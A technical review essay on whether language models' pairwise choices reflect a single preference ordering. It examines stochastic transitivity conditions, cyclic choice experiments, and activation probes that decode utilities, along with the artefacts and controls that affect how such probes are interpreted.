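Asking the same questions many times gives a probability for each choice. An internal ordering limits what these probabilities can be, and the limits depend on what one assumes about the noise.

Suppose each option has a fixed utility, and the model adds a random error to it before each comparison. The errors are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The probability of choosing the better option then depends only on the gap in utility and never falls as the gap widens. If A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the others, so P(A over C) is at least as large as both P(A over B) and P(B over C). This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity.

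Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that P(A over C) be at least one half whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half. Any Thurstonian model with independent errors satisfies this condition, even if the options have different variances. In the formula given earlier, the option with the higher mean is chosen more than half the time, and the variances affect only how much more.

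The bell curve matters here. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, describe a set of unusual dice that can beat one another in a cycle, and three of them are enough to show the problem:

- Die A has a 4 on four faces and a 0 on two.
- Die B has a 3 on every face.
- Die C has a 6 on two faces and a 2 on four.

Die A beats die B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and C beats A five-ninths of the time. More rolls don't remove this cycle, even though each die has a fixed average and the rolls are independent. A persistent cycle can therefore come from lopsided noise around fixed values. But it is unclear which ordering the noise would obscure, because the dice rank C, B, A by average and A, B, C by median.

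The last condition allows the chooser to have several orderings and draw one at random for each comparison, with the same probabilities whichever pair is offered. Any ordering of three options agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". The probabilities of these three choices, averaged over the orderings, must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, which is the triangle condition. Three probabilities of 0.6 add up to 1.8 and pass, while three of 0.7 add up to 2.1 and fail.

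When there are at most five options, choices that meet the triangle condition for every set of three fit some mixture of orderings. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used this fact to study people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose up to 15 times between each pair of five items. Their choices varied but were consistent with transitive preferences.

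The table applies the three conditions to some hypothetical choices:

| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(C over A) | Strong | Weak | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | pass | pass | pass |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | fail | pass | pass |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 | fail | pass | fail |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | fail | fail | pass |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | fail | fail | fail |

Choices that pass the strong condition always pass the other two. The triangle condition is more permissive about cycles than the weak condition, but neither implies the other, as Song and colleagues point out. The third row has no cycle, but no mixture of orderings could produce its probabilities.

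For language models, the result of the triangle test can depend on the temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles the effect of every logit margin, which raises a probability of 0.60 to 0.69. Three such probabilities in a cycle then add up to 2.08 instead of 1.80, so the cycle passes the test at temperature 1 and fails it at 0.5. Temperature doesn't affect the weak condition when the prompts stay fixed, because it never changes which of two answers is more likely.

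*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a single order of seven moral principles fits a model's judgements about which violations are worse. The judgements must match the order on every pair at least half the time in the lenient version, and at least 90% of the time in the strict version. A model could fail the strict version without any cycle in its judgements, because it treats two principles as almost equally important.

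### Evidence for several orderings

Chawla and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a single ordering can explain models' inconsistent choices. Seven open models compared every pair within each of four 50-item lists. They chose whom a runaway car should kill, which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities was larger, and which of two radioactive isotopes had the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and in four wordings.

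For every triad, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of the strong condition, then compared the average shortfall with 1,000 simulations of a chooser with one ordering and identical noise. The real shortfall was significantly larger for nearly every model and task. It was also larger when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately, with the typical excess ranging from 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on cities) to 9.2 points (OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas).

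Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the inconsistencies, however noisy the choices. This goes too far, because the strong condition follows from a single ordering only if the noise is the same for every option. Suppose that A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 3, 0.1 and 0.1. In a Thurstonian model, A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C practically always, and A beats C 75% of the time. The strong condition requires A to beat C at least as often as B does, so these choices violate it even though the mean utilities give the single ordering A, B, C. They list Thurstone's model among those that satisfy the strong condition, but the version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance.

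Unequal noise of this kind can't explain a true cycle, because it still satisfies the weak condition. The athlete, the executive and the old woman form a cycle in gpt-oss-20b's recorded choices. But they are only one of 19,600 triads, and with that many, a few may appear cyclic by chance. We can't tell from the average shortfall how many of the others are cyclic.

Biases in the answer format are another possible cause. The main analysis combines both orders equally, which rules out a constant position bias but not a preference for certain letters. Chawla and colleagues labelled the options with random letters, but in their published procedure each pair keeps the same two letters in every prompt. If a model favours "A" over "Q", the option labelled "A" has an advantage in that pair, and repeating the prompt does not remove it. Because the letters differ between pairs, this bias could look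 like a departure from a single ordering. Chawla and colleagues did not test for it separately.

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five orderings. For each comparison, it draws one of the orderings at random and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with some chance of flipping a coin instead. They report the effective number of orderings, which takes account of how often the model uses each one. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well:

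| Model | Car dilemmas | Jokes | Cities | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on car dilemmas and half-lives. On simulated data, the method correctly recovered up to four orderings but was less reliable with five, so the counts near 5 are the least certain.

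Some of the orderings look like moral outlooks. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the car dilemmas. The most common ordering (weight 59%) favours children and pregnant women, and another (26%) favours doctors and executives. These answers come from many people, who can be expected to disagree. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering is similar to the most common human one (correlation 0.68).

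In other cases the orderings are mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks Denver third among the 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. Denver is the 19th largest city in the country. Of the triads that include Denver, 13.8% violate the strong condition, compared with 5.7% of all triads. Several orderings in a model's choices are therefore not enough to show that it has several sets of values.

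The mixture also fails to explain some of the violations. The method found just one ordering in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. Among these, Gemma 4 31B's shortfall on the car dilemmas was still 3.3 percentage points larger than a single ordering with identical noise would predict, and Gemma 3 12B's on half-lives was 4.1 points larger. If the count of orderings is right, several orderings could not account for these cases, but unequal noise or a bias that depends on the pair could.

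It is also unclear what would select an ordering in models that answer without writing out any reasoning. Such a model does the same calculation every time for a fixed prompt, so it can't follow one ordering on one run and another on the next. Chawla and colleagues say only that the models behave as if they had several orderings, and they make no claim about the mechanism. A model that reasons first could actually switch orderings between runs, since its written reasoning may take a different direction each time.

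### What choices leave undecided

Even a perfect fit would not show that a model has several orderings. Take the earlier example of a model with three equally common orderings, and give the options in each ordering utilities of 3, 2 and 1:

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |

The model could be described as having three orderings, or as being indifferent, since each option has an average utility of 2, and making correlated errors. Both descriptions predict the same choices, so no number of separate comparisons between these options could decide between them. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish correlated noise from several orderings.

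If the probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to more than 2, both descriptions are wrong, but the model could still have a single ordering. Suppose that A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, that the model chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, and that pairing A with C lowers A's logit by 3. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 73% of the time. These choices fail all three conditions even though the model has a consistent ordering and uses it in every comparison. A model that compares options by several attributes, with no overall ordering, could produce the same probabilities.

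Choice experiments can still test a particular suspected source of interference. If a letter or a word causes the interference, replacing it should remove the cycle and leave the other choices unchanged. If the cycle persists after every such change, it could still come from unidentified interference, or the model could have no ordering of the three options.

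## Probe studies of preference in language models

A model's activations provide evidence about its preferences that its choices alone cannot. To decode preferences from activations, researchers usually fit utilities to the model's pairwise choices, train a linear probe to predict these utilities from the activations for each option alone, and test the probe on new options. If the probe succeeds, the activations for a single option contain information about whether the model would choose it over others, even when the model is not comparing them.

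A long list has too many pairs to ask the model about each one. The 6,000 tasks that Gilg and colleagues used, for example, form about 18 million pairs. To avoid asking about every pair, Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection, fit provisional utilities, and then add pairs whose outcomes have similar utilities and have appeared in few comparisons. This gives good utilities with fewer questions, but it also means that the model never answers all three questions for most triads on a long list.

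### Decoding utilities from single options

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's Thurstonian utility. The Thurstonian formula then gives a predicted choice for any pair of outcomes. These predictions were more accurate in larger models and in later layers. As models grew, the probes' accuracy approached that of the fitted utilities, which have a separate adjustable mean and variance for every outcome.

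The decoded variances could help diagnose cycles. If three options have widely separated means and small variances, noise is unlikely to explain a cycle among them. But accuracy only measures how often the model favoured the option with the higher decoded mean, so it does not show whether the variances are right.

The trend with size may arise because larger models have a clearer internal utility. It could also arise without one, if larger models' activations describe each outcome in more detail and their choices are easier to predict from such descriptions.

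Gilg and colleagues ran more demanding tests. They drew tasks from five collections and fitted the test utilities to a separate round of choices, so that chance errors in one round could not inflate the correlation between the probe's predictions and the test utilities. The correlation was about 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. It fell only slightly when they sorted the tasks into 14 topics, trained the probe on 13 and tested it on the one left out.

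These correlations allow a rough estimate of how often the decoded and fitted utilities would put two tasks in opposite orders. With a correlation of 0.87, the probe's errors have a standard deviation about half that of the utilities. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, two tasks whose decoded utilities are half a standard deviation apart have fitted utilities in the opposite order about 24% of the time for Gemma and 14% for Qwen. At a full standard deviation, the figures are about 8% and 2%. Some of these reversals would come from noise in the fitted utilities. Even so, a decoded ranking of three similar tasks is weak evidence about the order of any one pair.

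### How much the text alone predicts

A probe's predictions could correlate highly with the utilities without the probe detecting any evaluation. Gemma's least preferred tasks were harmful requests, so a probe that only detected harmfulness would predict part of the ranking. To test how well a task's content alone predicts the utilities, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on vectors from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a text encoder that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. The probes on the two models' own activations predicted the utilities better than the encoder probe did, and by a larger margin on unseen topics.

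The activations therefore contain something relevant to preference that the encoder's vectors lack. This may be a more detailed description of the tasks rather than an evaluation of them, since Gemma and Qwen are much larger than the encoder. But Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may also capture some evaluation, which would make the comparison too strict. They also found that a probe on Gemma's second layer already reached a correlation of about 0.6. The model has done little processing by that layer, so the correlation probably reflects the words in the task more than an evaluation of it.

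A probe that works on unseen topics may still be decoding a description. Earlier work had found directions for emotion concepts in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the decoding test with static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers wherever it appears. A probe could also decode emotions from averages of these vectors, even on new topics and in texts that did not name the emotion.

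A better test changes the preference while keeping the task the same. Gilg and colleagues added sentences such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese" to the prompt and measured how much the model's choices and the probe's scores changed. For tasks on the subject mentioned, the two changes correlated at about 0.95. They also wrote ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether the last sentence expressed interest in something or dislike of it. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50.

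The probe might be detecting a match between the task and a stated interest. The study tested this by giving the model conflicting instructions, for example to love mathematics but find cheese tedious, and then a mathematics problem about cheese. The instructions left open which feeling should take priority, yet changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.88. The score therefore reflects how the model weighs the two instructions. This is the study's best evidence that the probe detects more than a description of the task.

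The result still depends somewhat on the training examples. Gilg and colleagues refitted Gemma's utilities and probe five times, leaving out one collection of tasks each time. The utilities barely changed, correlating with the originals at 0.93 to 0.99. The probe's direction changed more, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.71 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical direction. In another experiment, they removed the probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest. The new probe did almost as well on familiar topics but badly on unseen ones. Two probes with similar test scores may therefore rely on different information and could rank a particular triad differently.

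### Personas and the idea of one ordering

Gilg and colleagues trained their main probe on the choices Gemma made as its default persona, a helpful assistant. They then prompted Gemma to play Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They paired 500 harmful requests with benign rewrites, placed a response fulfilling each request in the model's turn, and applied the probe at the end of the response. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the benign ones when Gemma played the assistant and 1.15 higher when it played Damien Kross.

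The text encoder did not show this reversal. On the same conversations, its probe scored the harmful versions 3.23 lower for the assistant and 1.01 lower for Damien Kross. A third persona, Aura, who believes she has subjective experience, reduced the gap in Gemma's scores without reversing it. So adding a persona to the prompt is not enough to cause the reversal.

However, the clean reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's message, where Gilg and colleagues had trained Gemma's probe, the gap shrank but kept its sign. In Qwen, the gap kept its sign at both positions.

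They also tested whether the assistant's probe could predict the other personas' choices. Damien Kross's utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, so a probe that always output the assistant's ranking would also score −0.15. The assistant's probe scored 0.24 on activations recorded under the Damien Kross prompt. They repeated this test with seven personas, including the assistant, and the probe beat the corresponding baseline for all 42 combinations of different training and test personas.

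Although the pattern is consistent, the transfer is often weak. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in Damien Kross's utilities. The probes also remained strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Among the six personas other than the assistant, a probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with the utilities of its training persona, but only 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was applied to. When Gilg and colleagues made Qwen a sadist by fine-tuning it instead of prompting it, transfer almost disappeared, with correlations of −0.10 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. Some transfer remained in a smaller Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned to play various characters.

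These results are evidence against the idea that a model has one preference ordering in every context. Gemma chooses differently as Damien Kross than as the assistant, and the decoded utilities partly follow the change. Anyone who says that a cycle departs from the model's ordering therefore has to specify which persona's ordering they mean. A shared direction in the activations doesn't imply a shared ordering, because the options' values along that direction can change with the persona.

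Changes of persona could produce a cycle. In the car dilemma, suppose that pairing the athlete with the executive brings out a persona that respects status, pairing the executive with the old woman brings out one that protects the weak, and pairing the old woman with the athlete brings out one that favours the young. The model would sacrifice the athlete in the first pairing, the executive in the second and the old woman in the third. Each choice would match the values active at the time, so none would be a performance error.

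This would provide a mechanism for switching between the several orderings that Chawla and colleagues propose, but it is speculative. Explicit instructions, usually a paragraph long, produced Damien Kross and the others, and there is no evidence yet that an ordinary pair of options has a comparable effect.

### Value, truth and assent

The same probe separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues took 500 of each that both models could reliably classify, and presented them either as something the user asked the model to say or as an answer the model had already given. The average scores for true and false statements differed by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen.

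The probe may still be measuring preference here, because a helpful assistant would rather say something true. Consistent with this, the difference in Gemma reversed, from 1.9 to −1.8, when the prompt described a compulsive liar. But the difference also reversed for the encoder's probe when the prompt contained an instruction to lie, so the wording of the conversation may alone explain the change.

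Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap without fitting utilities. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and recorded its activations just before it answered. They calculated the first principal component, the direction along which these activations varied most. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's answer.

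Lu and colleagues derived a second axis from judgements of whether words like "gain" and "loss" are positive or negative, and a third from judgements of simple facts, such as whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. The words' positions on the first two axes correlated at 0.96. For the statements about letters, positions on the first and third axes correlated at 0.995. They conclude that one "valence-assent axis" represents both what is good and what the model accepts as true. They found such an axis in all eight models they tested. In smaller models, it matched the model's own answers better than it matched the correct ones, which suggests that it tracks assent rather than truth.

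The near-perfect correlations overstate how alike the axes are. If a set of statements falls into two well-separated groups, true and false, any two axes that separate the groups will give highly correlated positions, even if they order the statements within each group differently. A preference among three similar options depends on that finer ordering. The activations also come from just before the model answers, so the axis may partly represent the answer it is about to give.

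If a preference probe reads something like valence or assent, its ranking depends on how researchers phrase the options. In a dilemma where the model chooses whom a car should kill, a probe given the words "a male athlete" and "an old woman" might rank the people by how pleasant the descriptions are. Given "The car should hit the athlete", it might measure how far the model agrees. The two rankings could easily be opposites, because agreeing with the sentence means choosing the athlete's death. A probe that reads only valence could do well on a list that runs from receiving a kayak to an asteroid strike, but it would be of little use for ranking a kayak, a horse and a parrot.

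### Human labels and the model's own choices

Many preference probes learn from human judgements instead of the model's choices. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained probes to predict which of two words is more positive, some on models' own answers and others on labels that people had assigned to the words. They consider the models' answers better for studying a model's own biases, and used the human labels for models that could not answer coherently.

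They then applied the probes to questions that models often refuse to answer. Mistral, for example, refused to answer whether one country was more positive than another, but its probe tended to rank European countries as more positive than African ones. This ranking indicates that Mistral's activations link some countries more closely with positive words, but it can't show that the model would choose in that order.

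In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) used human labels to test whether models contain more information about quality than their answers show. Their prompt presents two texts and ends by stating that the better one is "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". They run the model on both versions, record the activations at the final token, and subtract one set from the other. This cancels most of what the two prompts share, which should leave the difference between a statement the model treats as true and one it treats as false.

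One kind of probe was trained on human labels, while the other takes the first principal component of the differences and needs no labels. On comparisons of chatbot replies, both reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.8 out of 1. Across six further datasets on text quality and common sense, the label-free probes agreed with people more than the models' own answers did for every model except the smallest, even when those answers were averaged over both orders. The label-free probes also transferred well between datasets, with probes from each of the other five scoring 0.98 or 0.99 at picking the sensible ending to a story.

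This looks much like a performance error, because the judgement in the activations is better than the one in the answer. But these questions, like the addition problems, have an outside standard of correctness, which a preference for a kayak over a horse lacks.

A probe that predicts human labels may also be detecting the model's knowledge of what people prefer. A publisher, for example, can know which novel the public will buy and still prefer another. A probe trained on sales figures and applied to her brain would find her knowledge of what sells, and her choice of the other novel would not be an error. Probes trained without labels avoid part of this problem, but Maiya and colleagues still judge them by how well they match human judgments. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that pretrained models encode preference information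 before any fine-tuning. Such models have learned only to predict text, which makes it more likely that this information is about what people like.

Kirin tested probes on pairs of replies from another dataset, using a small model, Ouro-2.6B. A linear probe identified the reply that people preferred only 61.5% of the time. Kirin had originally reported 95.2% for a more complex probe, but that test always placed the preferred reply first. A rerun gave 94.9%, which fell to 19.2% when the replies were swapped. Averaged over both orders, the probe's accuracy was 64.7%. It had mostly learned to favour the first position, so a probe can evidently have a position bias separate from the model's.

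### Cyclic triads in the probe studies

None of these studies examined cyclic triads with a probe. Mazeika and colleagues measured how often choices form cycles and separately tested how well probes predict choices, but did not report the probes' outputs for the cyclic triads.

The choices that Gilg and colleagues used to fit utilities would be poorly suited to detecting cycles. They randomly assigned each pair to one order, which balances position bias over the whole pool but not within a triad, so position bias alone could produce an apparent cycle. For a later experiment, they had Gemma choose between every pair of 100 tasks, five times in each order, which gives 161,700 complete triads. Most of these triads should be easy to rank because the tasks span the whole range of utilities, but any stable cycles could be compared directly with the probe's scores.

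The probes of Maiya and colleagues could in principle produce cyclic preferences themselves, because each score comes from a prompt that contains both texts in a pair. The researchers checked the scores against human labels one pair at a time and did not test whether the scores for three texts were consistent with one another.

Kirin came closest to testing whether preference belongs to each option or only to the comparison. One small neural network scored each reply separately, and another read the activations for both replies together. If the comparison added information these networks could use, the second should have done better. It identified the preferred reply in 65.6% of pairs, against 64.9% for the first, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points. Under the rule Kirin had set beforehand, the result was inconclusive. Average accuracy could also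 miss such an effect, since it would hardly change if preference depended strongly on the comparison in only a few pairs.

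## Why a probe can report an ordering the model lacks

A preference probe usually gives each option one number. Such a probe therefore ranks any three options consistently, even if the model chooses among them in a cycle or its activations contain nothing about preference. To find out whether a model has an ordering, researchers need a measurement that can also produce a cyclic result.

### One number per option

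If a probe scores A above B and B above C, it must score A above C. This is true whether the probe is a weighted sum or a large neural network, and whether the activations come from a trained model, an untrained one or a random number generator. The ranking's consistency therefore shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely the model is to have an ordering. Adding a variance for each option, as Mazeika and colleagues do, doesn't change this, because the option with the higher mean is still predicted to win more than half the time.

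A linear probe trained on comparisons has the same limit, since its score for a pair, d(x, y), is a score for x minus a score for y. If we add up the pair scores around a triad, each option's own score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

d(A, B) + d(B, C) + d(C, A) = 0

A predicted cycle would require three positive scores or three negative ones, and neither can add up to zero.

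This assumes that the probe is linear and has no constant term. If the probe adds a constant b to every score, the three scores around the cycle sum to 3b, and a large enough b makes the probe favour whichever option comes first in each subtraction. The probe then predicts a cycle, but reversing every subtraction reverses the cycle. A probe that cubed the difference on each dimension before adding them up could predict a real cycle, just as a chooser who weighs differences that way can have one.

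*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training. A Bradley-Terry reward imposes a total ordering on the replies, whatever the people who compared them preferred.

### Labels that have already lost the cycle

Even a probe that could represent a cycle would not learn one from fitted utilities. Suppose the model chooses A over B in 90% of trials, B over C in 90%, and C over A in 60%. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry utilities are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42. They imply that the model chooses A over C about 70% of the time, but it does so only 40% of the time.

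The fit misses the cycle because it uses only each option's total number of wins. With equally many trials per pair, the best-fitting utilities are the ones that give every option as many expected wins as it actually had. A second model, with no cycle at all, can have the same totals:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Wins for A, B and C in 100 trials per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic model | 90% | 90% | 40% | 130, 100, 70 |
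| Transitive model | 60% | 60% | 70% | 130, 100, 70 |

Both models get the same three utilities, so a probe would learn from the same three numbers for either model. Even if its ranking of A, B and C matched those numbers perfectly, we couldn't tell which model the ranking came from.

In a more symmetrical cycle, where each option beats the next 70% of the time, all three options have 100 wins and equal utilities. But a probe's scores will almost never be exactly equal, so small errors would produce a ranking anyway.

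A related problem arises in studies with thousands of options, where an option's utility depends mostly on how it compares with options outside the triad. A higher label for A than for C means that A does better against the pool as a whole, but the model may still always choose C over A. Before training a probe, researchers can check for this by asking the model about all three pairs directly and comparing its answers with those the fitted utilities predict.

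### Kirin's withdrawn claim

Kirin's study of how the model Ouro stores preference shows how easy it is to misread these probes. In the first version, Kirin concluded that preference in Ouro was "predominantly relational", meaning that it lay in the comparison between two replies and not in each reply separately. The main evidence was a large gap in accuracy between two linear probes. One used the difference between two replies to predict which one a person had preferred, and was right 84.5% of the time. The other labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, and was right only 21.75% of the time. Kirin withdrew this evidence in November 2026.

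Even if the numbers had been right, the gap could not have supported the conclusion. Both probes rank a pair by scoring each reply and subtracting one score from the other, so they differ only in how Kirin trained them. When Kirin used both to rank the same pairs, they picked the preferred reply 61.5% and 60.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

The original numbers came from a mistake in splitting the data. Each pair of replies gave the difference probe two examples, the difference and its negative, and Kirin had split the examples between the training and test sets without keeping those from the same pair together. The test set therefore contained exact negatives of training examples. If a linear probe with no constant term gets an example right, it also gets the negative right.

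The same mistake had the opposite effect on single replies, lowering the probe's accuracy. In 74% of cases, the other reply from the pair was in the training set, with the same conversation before it and the opposite label. The probe tended to give the tested reply the label it had been trained to give for that conversation, which was wrong. When both replies in each pair were kept on the same side of the split, accuracy rose to 54.9%.

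The more complex probe, whose accuracy fell from 95.2% to 64.7% once Kirin averaged over both orders, was a neural network with a strong position bias. To measure the bias, let s(x, y) be the network's score with x first, where a positive score favours x. Kirin split the scores for a preferred reply c and a rejected reply r into two parts:

- content: ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]
- order: ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

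The order part was on average 1.5 times as large as the content part. In 75.8% of pairs, the network favoured whichever reply came first, both before and after the swap.

Kirin had checked for an order effect in the first version but missed it, because the check relied on a correlation, which does not change when the same constant is added to every score. Swapping the replies in 100 pairs moved the scores in opposite directions, with a seemingly reassuring correlation of −0.94. The constant also distorted the accuracy measured during training. With the preferred reply always first, accuracy over five rounds of training rose from 83.3% to 95.2% and then fell to 62.4%. Averaged over both orders, it went from 63.7% to 65.3%, with no peak in between.

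The correction in the second version introduced a new error. Kirin shortened long conversations by cutting off the end, the only place where the two replies differ. This made the two texts identical in 7.7% of the test pairs, and Kirin's scoring rule counted all of these pairs as failures, which lowered the difference probe's accuracy by four to five percentage points.

It is still unclear whether preference in Ouro is relational, because the network that read both replies together led the one that scored them separately by only 0.7 points, an inconclusive difference. In two secondary comparisons, the lead was −0.3 points with activations from all four of Ouro's passes through its layers and 0.0 with a fine-tuned version of the model. Both intervals stayed below one point.

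The separate-scoring network also beat the linear probe by 3.3 points, so most of the pair network's lead over the linear probe came from being nonlinear. If Kirin had compared only those two, it would have been easy to credit the lead to comparing the replies instead. Even a clear lead for the pair network would not have revealed any cycles, because the people who labelled the data chose between just two replies to each conversation.

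### Controls for other artefacts

A flexible probe can do well by memorising its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave each word a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could solve it only by memorising these assignments.

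A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, which used arbitrary labels. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the network did nearly as well on the control, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the control score to 80.6% and left the real score almost unchanged.

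Memorisation is less of a problem for most preference probes, because researchers test them on options that were not in the training set, where memorised scores don't help. Probes that compare pairs are at greater risk, since the same option can appear in both training and test pairs. Hewitt and Liang also tested bilinear probes, which multiply two activation vectors and are a natural choice for comparing options. These probes scored 89.0% on a task about grammatical links between words and 82.4% on the control task.

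Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from words to whole sentences. One possibility is to build the control around a feature that many texts share. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with an activation's position in a model's written reasoning. One control gives each position a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. A preference study could do the same with topics. If a probe did no better on the real utilities than on utilities shuffled within each topic, it would have learned which topics the model favours but not how to rank three tasks on the same topic.

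*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The paper proposes instead measuring how much information about a property the activations lose under a chosen transformation. According to Belinkov, later work found the two approaches almost equivalent.

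A ranking can also come from the text itself, which is why Gilg and colleagues compared their probes with one trained on a text encoder. Another useful baseline is the same language model with random weights. Belinkov reviews several studies in which probes decoded much information from such networks, whose activations still depend on the words they receive. If a probe on an untrained network also ranked the athlete above the executive and the executive above the old woman, the ranking would not require any values that the model acquired in training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using this baseline, keeping probes simple, and checking whether findings hold across random seeds and data splits.

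None of these controls would detect a direction in the activations whose meaning changes with the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people pulling documents and business cards out of pockets and briefcases.

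Each dataset on its own would have suggested a clear and different meaning for the neuron. Random directions gave the same impression. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, compared with 14% of sets of randomly drawn sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to each dataset occupying its own region of BERT's activation space, where neighbouring sentences tend to be alike.

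A direction that follows preference among chat requests could therefore follow age or occupation among the possible victims of a runaway car. To check for this, researchers can test whether the probe predicts choices within each kind of option, and whether probes trained on different pools rank the triad in the same order. The rankings matter more here than the directions. Gilg and colleagues found that probes for seven personas pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09, but each still predicted the other personas' utilities to some extent.

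### Reading both options in one prompt

All these controls test whether a ranking reflects the model, but the ranking itself still can't be cyclic. One way to make a cycle visible is to read each option's value from the prompt in which the model has to choose. Let d(x, y) now be the decoded value of x minus the decoded value of y, both read from a prompt that contains x and y. The quantity to examine is the cyclic sum:

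d(A, B) + d(B, C) + d(C, A)

If each option's value doesn't depend on what it appears with, the sum is zero. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024), Singh and Davidov show more generally that a single score per option can account for all the comparisons exactly when the sum is zero for every triad.

A sum other than zero does not have to mean a cycle. Suppose the athlete has a value of 1.4 beside the executive, the executive is always at 0.9 and the old woman always at 0.2. The result depends on the athlete's value beside the old woman:

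| Athlete's value beside the old woman | Athlete − executive | Executive − old woman | Old woman − athlete | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

In the second row, the athlete's value depends on the alternative, but he still comes out ahead of both of the others. Only the last row is a cycle, because its three differences all have the same sign. Measurement error will keep the sum from being exactly zero, so researchers would need to compare it with the sums for triads where the model's choices are clearly transitive.

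The prompts must list each pair in both orders, because a language model computes the activations for each token from only that token and the ones before it. If the athlete comes first and the text before him is the same, his activations are the same whether the executive or the old woman follows. Only the second option's value can depend on the other option, so using a single order could hide a change in the athlete's value.

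A single order can also create a false cycle. If the probe reads every option 1.5 lower when it comes second, then listing the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A adds 1.5 to each difference and 4.5 to the sum. Averaging over both orders removes this effect. Write v(x | y) for the value of x when it comes second, after y. The values of the options that come first cancel, and the cyclic sum becomes half of

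[v(A | B) − v(A | C)] + [v(B | C) − v(B | A)] + [v(C | A) − v(C | B)].

Each bracket measures how much one option's value depends on the option before it, so a constant penalty for coming second cancels too. Researchers could also list both options twice and read the second mentions, which come after both options have appeared.

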